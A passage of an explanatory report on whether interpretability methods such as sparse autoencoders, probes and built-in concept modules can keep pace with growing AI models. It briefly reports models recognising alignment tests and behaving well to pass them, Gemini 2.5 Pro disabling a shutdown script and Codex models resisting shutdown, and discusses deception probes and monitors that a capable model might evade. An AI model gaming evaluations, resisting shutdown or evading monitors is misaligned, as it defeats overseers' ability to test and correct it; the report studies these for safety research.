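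His team changed its research to match. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a specific safety problem, finds a measurable version of it in today's models and tries the simplest methods first.

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took one pair of contrasting prompts, used the model's activations on them to find a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised a test, and SAEs did no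 better than this simple subtraction. But the direction might also have contained something that caused bad behaviour by itself. Google DeepMind doubts this, but considers it important to check.

Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. While solving a series of maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The DeepMind team read its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. In later tests by another group, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same instruction.

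If researchers only need to answer a short list of questions about a model, their work need not grow with the number of features. Going from a million features to a billion multiplies the labelling by a thousand, but a list of 20 safety questions stays the same length. However, researchers have to answer the questions again for each new model, and the answers may become harder to get. They often use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to recognise one property. A reader of Nanda's post mentioned probes that detected strategic deception with 95 to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to a new generation of models. Auditors would therefore have to test their probes again on each generation, and they would need real examples of deception to test them on. They would still have to keep up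 with new models, but with much less work than labelling every feature.

### Aiming a dictionary at a subject

Researchers can also train an SAE on a narrower range of text. By Anthropic's rule of thumb, an SAE needs more latents to capture a rarer concept, but how rare a concept is depends on the text. If a concept appears once in 50,000 tokens of virology papers, the rule suggests that an SAE trained on those papers would need only about 50,000 latents to capture it.

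One way to do this is to keep a general SAE and train a small one on whatever it misses. If $G(x)$ is the general SAE's reconstruction of an activation $x$, the small SAE $S$ learns to reduce

$$\lVert x - G(x) - S(x) \rVert^2$$

while keeping few latents active. The general SAE already accounts for grammar and other common features, which leaves the small one free to spend its latents on the subject.

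Researchers tried this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using school and college textbooks. The small SAE found rarer concepts than an SAE trained from scratch on the same books. In a blind comparison, raters also judged its latents to be more specific to the subject, but the small SAE was slightly worse at preserving the model's predictions. Continuing to train the general SAE on the textbooks hardly changed its latents, so it revealed almost nothing new. This was a small experiment on one model, with subjects chosen for convenience. Textbooks are also much easier to collect than text from a model that is deceiving someone.

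Google DeepMind concluded from its own work that SAEs are good at finding unexpected things, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better by building a set of examples of it. A targeted dictionary is most useful between these two cases, when someone knows the subject but not which concepts within it matter. For example, an auditor may suspect that a model has dangerous knowledge of viruses without knowing what that knowledge consists of.

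### Dangers that nobody thought to look for

One objection to relying on partial understanding is that auditors can't look for a danger they haven't imagined. A commenter on Nanda's post described an AI that decides to enslave people for their own good. A probe for hostility would miss this AI because it isn't hostile. Showing that a model has no deceptive tendencies is also much harder than showing that it has some, since the unexplained part of the model could always contain one.

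Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, depend on the clean structure that researchers can find and not on the long tail of messy special cases, though he admits he can't be sure. The pragmatic view depends heavily on this guess. If he is right, auditors can leave most of the tail unexplained, but if a dangerous tendency can arise from the tail, a targeted search could miss it.

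Another commenter suggested that near-complete understanding would be enough, because someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Nanda doubted this. A part that seems understood might still carry hidden information in the exact values of its activations, and thousands of individually sensible rules might combine into something nobody foresaw. The field is also far from 99.9%. According to a reply in the same discussion, no explanation so far accounts for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain.

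Nanda proposes using interpretability as one layer of evidence among several. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought misses 20% of deceptive acts, and a probe misses 40%. If their misses are independent, only 8% of deceptive acts get past both. If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, 20% get past both and the probe adds nothing. A weak tool can therefore be valuable if it fails in different cases from the others. But the tools may fail in the same cases when a capable model knows about both and is trying to evade them.

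Layered monitoring also helps with false alarms. If a model has a million conversations a day and 10 involve deception, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. People can't investigate them all, but a slower, more thorough AI monitor could.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a DeepMind post, asks researchers to compare their methods with simple alternatives that ignore a model's internals. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay criticising this view, argues that such comparisons select for work that scores well, even if it doesn't produce understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post made a similar point, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. The DeepMind team accepts that some of the field should keep doing open-ended research, though its members disagree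 about how much. Their position seems right to me only if someone funds that research, and a search for unknown dangers is harder to justify than tools for known ones.

### Building concepts into the model

A reader of Nanda's post described a more ambitious use of interpretability, in which researchers learn how a model produces its intelligence and then build a new model from the parts they understand. Nobody can do that yet, but developers can impose some structure before training so that they don't have to recover it afterwards.

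In November 2025, OpenAI tried to make models easier to understand by building weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most of the weights to be zero. In an ordinary network with 1,000 neurons in each layer, a neuron can depend on a billion paths through the three layers below it. If each neuron keeps only ten connections, that number falls to 1,000, which makes the mechanism far easier to trace. However, a sparse model needs much more computing power than an ordinary model of the same ability. Google DeepMind wrote a month later that it saw no signs of such techniques becoming efficient enough for frontier models.

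Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a cheaper method. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, several at a time, instead of always predicting the next one. Most of it is an ordinary transformer. The difference comes at the end, where a transformer would normally pass its final activation $h$ straight to the output layer. Steerling first sends $h$ through a concept module, which splits it into three parts:

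$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The part $\hat{k}$ is a sum over more than 33,000 known concepts, which have names and descriptions. For each concept, the module estimates a probability $k_i$ that it is present and multiplies that probability by a learned direction $K_i$, so $\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$. The part $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over a much larger set of unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains.

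The output layer gives each possible token $y$ a score $\ell_y$ by multiplying the activation by that token's weights $W_y$. Because this step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose the word "goal" gets a score of 8, with 3 from known concepts, 4 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual. A user can break down the 3 by concept and find, say, that football contributed 2.5. These figures are exact, whereas an SAE fitted after training gives only an approximation. The user can also strengthen or suppress the football concept without retraining, by changing how much of its direction the model uses.

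The names come from Atlas, a system that Guide Labs built. A language model first tagged 44 million short passages of text. Atlas then merged about 14 million distinct tags into the list of concepts, and a smaller model used that list to label 1.5 trillion tokens of training data. Madsen and colleagues checked some of the names by showing people words associated with a concept and asking how well various names fitted. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. This was a pilot study, so it doesn't show that each of the 33,000 names is accurate.

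Each label covers a passage, not a token. During training, the module therefore combines its estimates for the masked tokens in a passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

If it gives football a probability of 0.5 on one token, 0.2 on another and 0 elsewhere, the result for the passage is 0.6. Training then pushes this number towards 1 if the passage is labelled football and towards 0 if it isn't.

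The model could pass this test even if its concepts also contained other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To discourage this, they sometimes replace the module's estimates with the true labels during training. They also train the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss, penalise overlap between the two groups, and randomly drop the residual so that the model doesn't learn to rely on it.

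### What happened at larger scale

Madsen and colleagues tested whether these constraints would harm performance more as models grew. They trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, over three orders of magnitude of compute. At each compute budget, they trained models of several sizes and found the size that gave the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

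The results of such experiments usually follow power laws. If $C$ is the compute budget, the best model size grows roughly as $C^a$, and developers can use the exponent $a$ to decide how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. Adding the concept module shifted the exponents by a small, fixed amount for each type of model. If it changed $a$ from 0.50 to 0.52, for example, the best size would grow 36-fold instead of 32-fold with a thousand times more compute. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the overhead of interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

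That conclusion needs some care, because the effect of a fixed shift in an exponent can grow with scale. A change in the best model size is fairly harmless, since the developer can build a slightly different model. But if the exponent for the loss became worse, the gap would widen with each increase in compute. The experiments are good evidence that this didn't happen within the range tested, but a very small difference could still matter at scales far beyond it.

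The researchers also tracked four measures of interpretability, and all of them improved with compute in both types of model:

| Measure | What improved |
|---|---|
| Concept loss | The module identified the labelled concepts more accurately |
| Independence loss | Known and unknown concepts overlapped less |
| Concept contribution | More of each token's score came from concepts and less from the residual |
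| Known concept alignment | The tokens that a concept most promoted matched its name better |

They then used the small models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, which they trained on 1.2 trillion tokens followed by another 150 billion. For loss they used a standard formula,

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the experiments determine the other values. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The prediction was within 0.11 nats of the actual loss, which means that the probability the model typically gave to the right token was about 10 to 12% off the forecast. The predictions for three of the four interpretability measures were also close.

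Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is better evidence than DeepMind had in 2025 that a model can have built-in interpretability without losing much performance. The result is also a small version of the scaling law Goodfire predicted, although it applies to a model built to be interpreted and not to interpretability in general.

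### How much of Steerling people can understand

The four measures concern the concept module, which is only the last step before the output layer. The module can show that football raised the score of "goal", but not why the transformer below it marked football as relevant. Most of the model's computation happens in that transformer, which remains as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

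Even within the module, the measures are less demanding than they sound. Concept contribution counts unknown concepts as well as known ones. In the "goal" example it is

$$\frac{3 + 4}{3 + 4 + 1} = 0.875$$

although the named concepts supply only 3 of the 8 points. A model could score a perfect 1 with every point coming from concepts that nobody has named. The score can also rise simply because the unknown concepts get better at capturing what the known ones miss, which is exactly what Steerling trains them to do. Someone would still have to explain those unknown concepts afterwards, presumably with the same automated methods that researchers use on SAE latents.

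Concept loss and independence loss are also training objectives, so it isn't surprising that larger models do better on them. Known concept alignment is the most informative of the four measures because training doesn't directly reward it. Its improvement suggests that the model uses a concept's direction for something close to what the concept's name describes. But an AI judge scores it, and only for a sample of the known concepts.

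An auditor would learn little about a model's intentions from any of this. The labels describe the subject and style of a text, so a concept for deception could be active when Steerling writes about a con artist and inactive when it misleads a user about a tax form. A plan the model forms in earlier layers might reach the module only as a series of ordinary words.

The module's share of a model's parameters also depends on how many concepts it contains. That share is 4% in Steerling, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to be less than 1% at frontier scale if they build the module in the same way. But Steerling's module has only 33,000 known concepts, and Olah guesses that Claude 3 Sonnet has more than a billion features. Giving each of a billion concepts its own direction of 4,000 numbers would take 4 trillion parameters, 500 times as many as Steerling has. Compressing the directions, as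 Guide Labs already does for unknown concepts, would reduce that total considerably, but a module that had to grow with the number of features might not shrink as a share of the model.

Steerling is also far from the frontier in scale. Its training took about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, roughly 150 times as many, and today's leading models are probably well above that threshold. To use the method at that scale, a developer would have to commit to it before an expensive training run, based on trends measured in much smaller models. The method would not help explain the opaque models that companies have already trained.

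## How fast each side would have to grow

For models that companies have already trained in the ordinary way, coverage depends on how fast the amount to explain grows and how much correct explanation a given amount of computing power can produce. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, described an early version of this problem in which the limit was how much a person can take in, as in Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection. Sarkar suspected that explainability would never win the race, but thought this mattered less than it seems, partly because many uses of AI have low stakes.

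AI explainers can read far more than people can, so they are limited mostly by compute. Whether they can keep up therefore depends on growth rates. The model below gives a condition for keeping up that a reader can check. It is a simplification made for this report to organise the dispute, not a published result, and nobody has measured all of its inputs.

### The condition

Let $C$ be the compute that a developer uses to train the subject model, and suppose that everything else changes with $C$ as a power law:

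- The number of items to explain grows as $C^a$. An item could be a feature, a connection between features or a question about safety.
- The compute needed to explain one item grows as $C^b$ if explainers get no better.
- Better explainers divide that compute by $C^g$.

If an exponent is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in $C$ multiplies the quantity by ten. If it is 1, the quantity also rises a hundredfold, and if it is 0, nothing changes. (The $a$ in the discussion of Steerling was a different exponent.)

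To keep coverage constant, researchers have to explain the same fraction of the items in every model. The compute this takes is proportional to the number of items times the compute per item:

$$\text{explaining compute} \propto C^a \times \frac{C^b}{C^g} = C^{a+b-g}$$

Dividing by the training compute gives the share, which is the explaining compute as a percentage of the training compute:

$$\text{share} \propto \frac{C^{a+b-g}}{C} = C^{a+b-g-1}$$

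The share stays the same if $a+b-g$ equals 1. It rises if the sum is greater than 1 and falls if it is smaller.

Suppose a developer can explain a model well enough using a hypothetical 1% of its training compute, and then trains a successor with a hundred times as much compute. With $a = b = 0.5$ and $g = 0$, the successor has ten times as many items, and each takes ten times as much compute to explain. The compute needed for explanation rises a hundredfold, as training compute does, so the share stays at 1%.

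Suppose researchers have to explain every pair of features. Ten times as many features make about a hundred times as many pairs, so $a$ is 1. The compute needed for explaining rises a thousandfold, and the share goes from 1% to 10%. But if explainers also improve enough to cut the compute per item tenfold, $g$ is 0.5 and the share stays at 1%.

The table shows these and some other cases, always for a hundredfold rise in $C$ and a share that starts at 1%:

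| Items to explain | $a$ | $b$ | $g$ | Explaining compute | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of safety questions | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | ×10 | 0.1% |
| Features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | ×100 | 1% |
| Features, with better explainers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ×10 | 0.1% |
| Pairs of features | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | ×1,000 | 10% |
| Pairs, with better explainers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ×100 | 1% |
| Groups of three features | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | ×10,000 | 100% |

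With its pragmatic approach, Google DeepMind aims for the case with a fixed list of questions. But if the questions get so much harder that each answer takes a hundred times as much compute, $b$ is 1 and the share stays at 1%.

### Where the exponents might come from

The values of 0.5 are guesses based on how models are usually scaled. Developers usually divide extra compute about evenly between a larger model and more training data, so the number of parameters grows roughly as $C^{0.5}$. If features grow in proportion to parameters, $a$ is 0.5. The compute needed to run a model on one token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so if testing an explanation always takes the same number of runs, $b$ is 0.5 too.

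Theory gives some support for linking the number of features to the number of parameters. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute many simple logical functions at once, such as whether two features are both present. They proved that computing $m$ features takes at least on the order of $m \log m$ parameters, and they designed a network that needs only slightly more. The number of features a layer can represent grows exponentially with its width, but the layer can't compute that many. The proof limits how many features a network of a given size can compute in an idealised class of problems, and a real model may have far fewer features than this limit allows.

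The ceiling also limits how many pairs a model can use. A detector for a particular combination of two features is itself a feature and takes up parameters. A model with 10 million features and a billion parameters has about 50 trillion pairs of features, but it can compute at most roughly a billion combinations, or one pair in 50,000. Setting $a$ to 1 is therefore too pessimistic if researchers only have to explain the pairs that the model has learned to use. It may still be right if they have to search all the pairs to find those, or if overlapping features affect each other by accident.

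Measurements of $a$ are harder to find. A survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), suggests that the number of features in superposition may grow with a model's capacity, but gives no rate. Madsen and colleagues point out that work on SAE scaling mostly enlarges the SAE and leaves the subject model unchanged. To estimate $a$, researchers would have to compare subject models of different sizes.

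Even then, the number of latents could overstate how many features an SAE has found. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider features with more than one dimension, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with dozens of latents, each active on a short arc. Each extra latent improves the reconstruction slightly, and if the feature is common, this can reduce the loss more than learning a rare new feature would. In a simulation with one feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When their artificial features also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra latents.

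The exponent $g$ may be the hardest to estimate, because better explainers are often larger and take more compute to run. If a new explainer needs a tenth as many tokens to explain a feature but ten times as much compute per token, the compute per feature stays the same. Researchers can also easily mistake a one-time improvement for a trend. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own features matched a simple baseline with only 0.8% of the training data. If a method also cut the compute needed for explanations a hundredfold, a share of 10% would fall to 0.1%. But if researchers had to explain pairs and explainers got no better after that, the share would return to 10% once $C$ had grown ten-thousandfold.

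$C$ is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so next year's model could contain more to explain even if its training used no more compute.

### Explaining a model while it trains

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, has proposed a condition much like $a+b-g \le 1$. Its 2025 post *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every training procedure has a matching procedure for explaining the result, whose running time grows no faster than the training time. The explaining procedure would build up its explanation as the model learns. If it took as long as the training, ARC would call that an "alignment tax of 100%" and consider it a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. But the condition limits only growth, so a tax that stayed at 10,000% would satisfy it too.

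ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which could be as large as the network and just as hard to follow. An algorithm would use them to estimate how often the model does something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is $10^{-18}$, so someone who only watched the model's outputs would need about $10^{18}$ samples to estimate it. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each separately, using about 3 million samples in total.

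ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the reasoning behind the conjecture. If an explanation has no more adjustable parts than the model, a random search should find it at least as quickly as it finds the model. However, some explanations are larger than the thing they explain. In the Game of Life, for example, the rules for switching cells on and off in a grid fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a regularity in the grid may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC's answer is that such a pattern only matters if it keeps arising by chance in a large grid, so a search that uses as much compute as running the grid should also find it.

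At the time, ARC had neither a strong argument for the conjecture in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample. In a later status report, an ARC researcher still hoped for a "manageable alignment tax", but admitted that the group did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying the structure a model has learned. Theory has therefore not shown that the condition is achievable.

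### What a fixed budget buys

Developers could also fix the share and let coverage change. ARC's plan is somewhat similar. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the explaining algorithm gets a certain compute budget and is scored on the importance of what it explains. If a developer in the pairs example keeps spending 1%, a hundredfold rise in $C$ cuts coverage to a tenth of what it was.

The loss may be smaller if researchers explain the most important items first. In the earlier Zipf's law example, the most common tenth of features accounted for 89% of all feature activity. But researchers would have to rank items before anyone has explained them, and how often a feature is active is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

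A developer able to devote the necessary share of its resources to interpretability may still choose not to. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, since companies may forgo oversight because of cost or negligence. Interpretability also competes with other safety work. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda imagines using human-level AI systems to inspect every SAE latent in detail, but he expects their time would be better spent on other methods of overseeing and controlling AI.

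### When every claim has to be right

Coverage can be high even when the conclusion that people care about is unreliable. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model will not sabotage its successor, and this rests on 20 independent claims about the model's features and circuits. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If about 95% of explanations are correct, a conclusion that depends on 20 of them probably rests on at least one false claim. For a 95% chance that all 20 are true, each would have to be about 99.74% reliable. With 200 claims, each would have to be about 99.974% reliable. The error rate therefore has to fall tenfold when the number of claims rises tenfold. More compute may not achieve that if it is only used to run more copies of the same explainer, which share the same mistakes.

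*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a similar problem, in which AI systems supervise stronger ones. Success depends on how fast each side improves at its role as its general ability grows. When supervision takes several steps, the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

The calculation underestimates the chance that all 20 claims are right if they tend to be wrong together. If the only possible error is one misunderstanding that would make all 20 wrong, that chance is 95%. The problem also matters less to an auditor who has other evidence, or who only needs to show that a model is dangerous.

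### Seven weeks at the top

An explanation that takes only a small share of compute can still arrive too late to be useful. Amodei wants interpretability to mature "in time to matter", but more compute doesn't shorten steps that must happen one after another. If explaining a model takes ten week-long rounds of guessing and testing, each building on the last, the work takes ten weeks.

By then a more capable model will often exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index. In 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 other models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

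Researchers probably have more time than is implied by that figure. Epoch counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader, even when the increase is within the margin of error. The leaders also come from several companies, so each company has longer between its own top models. And a new leader may be only slightly better than the last. According to Epoch, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. For comparison, OpenAI's o1 scored six points higher than o1-mini.

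Model diffing may also let researchers reuse much of the old explanation, though a small change in score doesn't guarantee a small change inside the model.

### Where the views part

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about the inputs. Pessimists expect the number of items to grow quickly, optimists expect slower growth, and those who favour partial understanding hope to work from a list that hardly grows.

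The quality of explanations is also in dispute. Better explainers may produce more accurate explanations, but it is unclear whether they improve fast enough to make up for subject models that are harder to interpret and conclusions that rest on more claims. Some models can now describe activations in words, and AI agents can run whole investigations. These tools might save compute and weeks of work if people can trust the results. People also disagree about what share of compute adequate coverage would take and whether developers would pay for it.

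## Whether larger models have more features and more that stays unexplained

The growth model uses a guess of 0.5 for $a$, the exponent for the number of features, which assumes that a model with ten times as many parameters has ten times as many features. OpenAI ran the most direct test of this in June 2024, comparing models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family.

### The GPT-4 family

Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI, so they could train SAEs on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, including GPT-4 itself. Outsiders usually have to compare models that also differ in design and data. The team recorded activations five-sixths of the way through each network, where they expected to find many features before the model narrowed them down to a prediction of the next token. They trained SAEs of various sizes on these activations and allowed each SAE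 32 active latents per token.

Larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced their error more slowly. Gao and colleagues show this in a graph without stating the exponents for how fast the error falls, so the exponents in this example are invented. If the error falls as $n^{-0.2}$ for a small model and $n^{-0.15}$ for a large one, where $n$ is the number of latents, then halving it takes 32 times as many latents for the small model and about 100 times as many for the large one. Cutting it to a quarter takes roughly 1,000 times as many for the small model and 10,000 for the large one. The difference between the models grows with the accuracy researchers want.

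Pessimists would predict this result. The simplest explanation is that larger models have more features, but they might also just use more features at once. Suppose every token activates 32 features in the small model and 64 in the large one, all equally strong and at right angles to each other. An SAE that can use only 32 latents per token can reconstruct the small model's activations completely, but it leaves half of the squared length of the large model's activations unexplained, even if it has a latent for every feature. It could do better by learning latents that each represent a pair of features that often occur together. Since there are far more pairs than features, the large model would then need a much bigger dictionary even if it had no more features than the small one.

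The test may also have understated the difference. The researchers ran the models on only 64 tokens of text at a time, which they thought might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. To see how much it captured, they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the altered model predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE gets 98.2% on a more common score, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

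The latents were also harder to interpret in GPT-4. Most GPT-2 small latents seemed to have a clear meaning, even when the researchers looked at random examples and not just the strongest ones. For GPT-4, a large fraction of random examples didn't fit a single concept well. Gao and colleagues thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might fix this, but they couldn't tell how much of the problem came from GPT-4 and how much from a dictionary too small for it.

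### The error that extra latents don't remove

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, with the number of latents and the number active at once as inputs. With 32 active latents, it comes to about

$$1 - \text{FVE} \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain $n$, so it stays at 0.20 however many latents the SAE has. By this formula, a million latents leave 36% of the variance unexplained, a billion leave 25% and a trillion leave 22%. The last two dictionary sizes are far larger than any the researchers trained. Allowing 128 active latents lowers this 20% minimum only to about 18%.

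The researchers weren't sure at first that there would be a floor. They suggested that part of an activation may not be sparse. Random noise, for example, isn't a sum of a few directions from any reasonable list, so extra latents would hardly help with it.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what SAEs miss. They ran existing SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations and recorded the unexplained residual for each one. Then they searched for a single linear rule that predicts the residual from the activation, and tested it on held-out activations.

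Suppose an activation has two numbers, and an SAE always rebuilds the first correctly but returns only half of the second. For the activation (3, 4) it returns (3, 2), leaving a residual of (0, 2). For (1, 6) the residual is (0, 3). The error is always half of the second number, so we can predict the residual from the activation without running the SAE. If the SAE instead went wrong in a different way for each combination of concepts, no such rule would predict the residual.

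For real SAEs, a linear rule predicted about half of the residual, ranging from 15 to 72% across individual SAEs. Another rule predicted the residual's size and accounted for more than 90% of its variation, ranging from 70 to 95% across individual SAEs.

An SAE therefore repeatedly misses some directions. Some of these probably belong to features it has no latent for yet, and a larger dictionary can capture those. As the dictionaries grew, the predictable part of the residual shrank. But in the middle layers the rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents was held fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat, though this result is based on fewer SAEs.

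If an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and half of that is predictable, a bigger dictionary might cut the predictable part from 15% to 5%, which would reduce the total unexplained variance to 20%. A dictionary that eliminated the predictable part would still leave 15% unexplained.

The nonlinear part seems to be more than meaningless noise. When the researchers added each part back to the SAE's reconstruction and ran the model, each improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. New SAEs trained separately on each part left 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained, compared with 54% of the predictable part, and the latents for the nonlinear part were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but they are too small to show that it contains none.

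Choosing the active latents more carefully, without changing the dictionary, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part.

Larger SAEs also had their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. For example, a small SAE might have an error of 0.4 on one token and 0.1 on another, while a larger one has 0.2 and 0.05. The extra latents halve both errors, but the first is still four times the second. This is a problem if the high-error tokens are the ones where a model does something unusual. But an auditor could use this pattern to predict where an explanation is likely to be incomplete.

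Adding latents therefore brings diminishing returns even if the model's features are all sparse and countable, and it may never capture structure that isn't sparse. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a separate channel for such structure. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that it exists in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They studied dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens and which many researchers had taken for a training fault. Some of these latents tracked a token's position in the text, and others reflected its part of speech. When the researchers removed the directions that the dense latents used and trained new SAEs on what was left, fewer new dense latents appeared, whereas a training fault alone should have produced them again.

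Dense latents are hard to label, so SAE designers often penalise them. If Sun and colleagues are right, a dictionary without dense latents looks tidier but either omits information or spreads it across rarer latents that each capture only part of it.

None of this establishes that the unexplained share rises with the size of the subject model. The formula with the 20% floor is for GPT-4 alone, and Engels and colleagues varied the dictionaries, not the size of models within one family. The evidence from the GPT-4 family covers the resources needed to reach a given error, but it doesn't include the floor for each model, which we would need to tell whether the unexplained share grows.

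### Latents that never activate

A dictionary's own statistics can look as if it has run out of things to find. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
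| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. One possible explanation is that Claude 3 Sonnet had few features left for the SAE to learn, which would make a complete list of them more feasible.

Results from a better training method undermine that reading. Only 7% of the latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, so it had more live latents than Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had twice as many latents in total. That comparison is between different models, but Gao and colleagues also compared methods on GPT-2 small, where up to 90% of latents died if nothing was done to prevent it.

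They used two remedies. At the start of training, they pointed each latent's encoder in the same direction as its decoder. They also added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed, which can bring them back into use. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the developers of the Qwen models, adopted the second remedy, and almost all of its dictionaries had a negligible number of dead latents. The share of dead latents therefore mainly reflects how well the training worked.

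A latent can also look dead when it only rarely activates. If it represents something that appears once in a billion tokens, a sample of 10 million has only about a 1% chance of including it. Some of the latents Anthropic counted as dead might have been this rare, though probably few, since learning such a rare concept takes a great many examples.

To reduce dead latents, Gao and colleagues' training method treats any latent that has not activated for 10 million tokens as dead and reuses it. They note that this more or less sets a minimum frequency of one activation in 10 million tokens. Under that rule, a latent for one of Olah's small coffee shops would have trouble staying in the dictionary, and researchers would see few dead latents while still missing the long tail of rare features.

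### One concept, many latents

A dictionary can also grow without capturing anything new. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The smallest had a single latent for weekdays. The one with 49,152 latents had a separate latent for each day, and the smallest SAE's weekday direction was close to their average. Researchers call this feature splitting. Counting latents would give seven features instead of one for the same model.

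To tell splitting from discovery, Bussmann and Leask compared each latent in a larger dictionary with its closest match in a smaller one. They scored how closely the two directions agreed, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning at right angles. They called a latent novel if its best match scored 0.7 or less. For example, a latent for the phrase "make sure" had no match above 0.36 in the smallest dictionary.

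They then checked the classification by copying latents from the 1,536-latent SAE into the 768-latent one, one at a time. This reduced the smaller SAE's error for 628 of the 657 latents classified as novel and increased it for 598 of the 879 others. The smaller SAE already had the information in those 598, so adding it again made the reconstruction overshoot.

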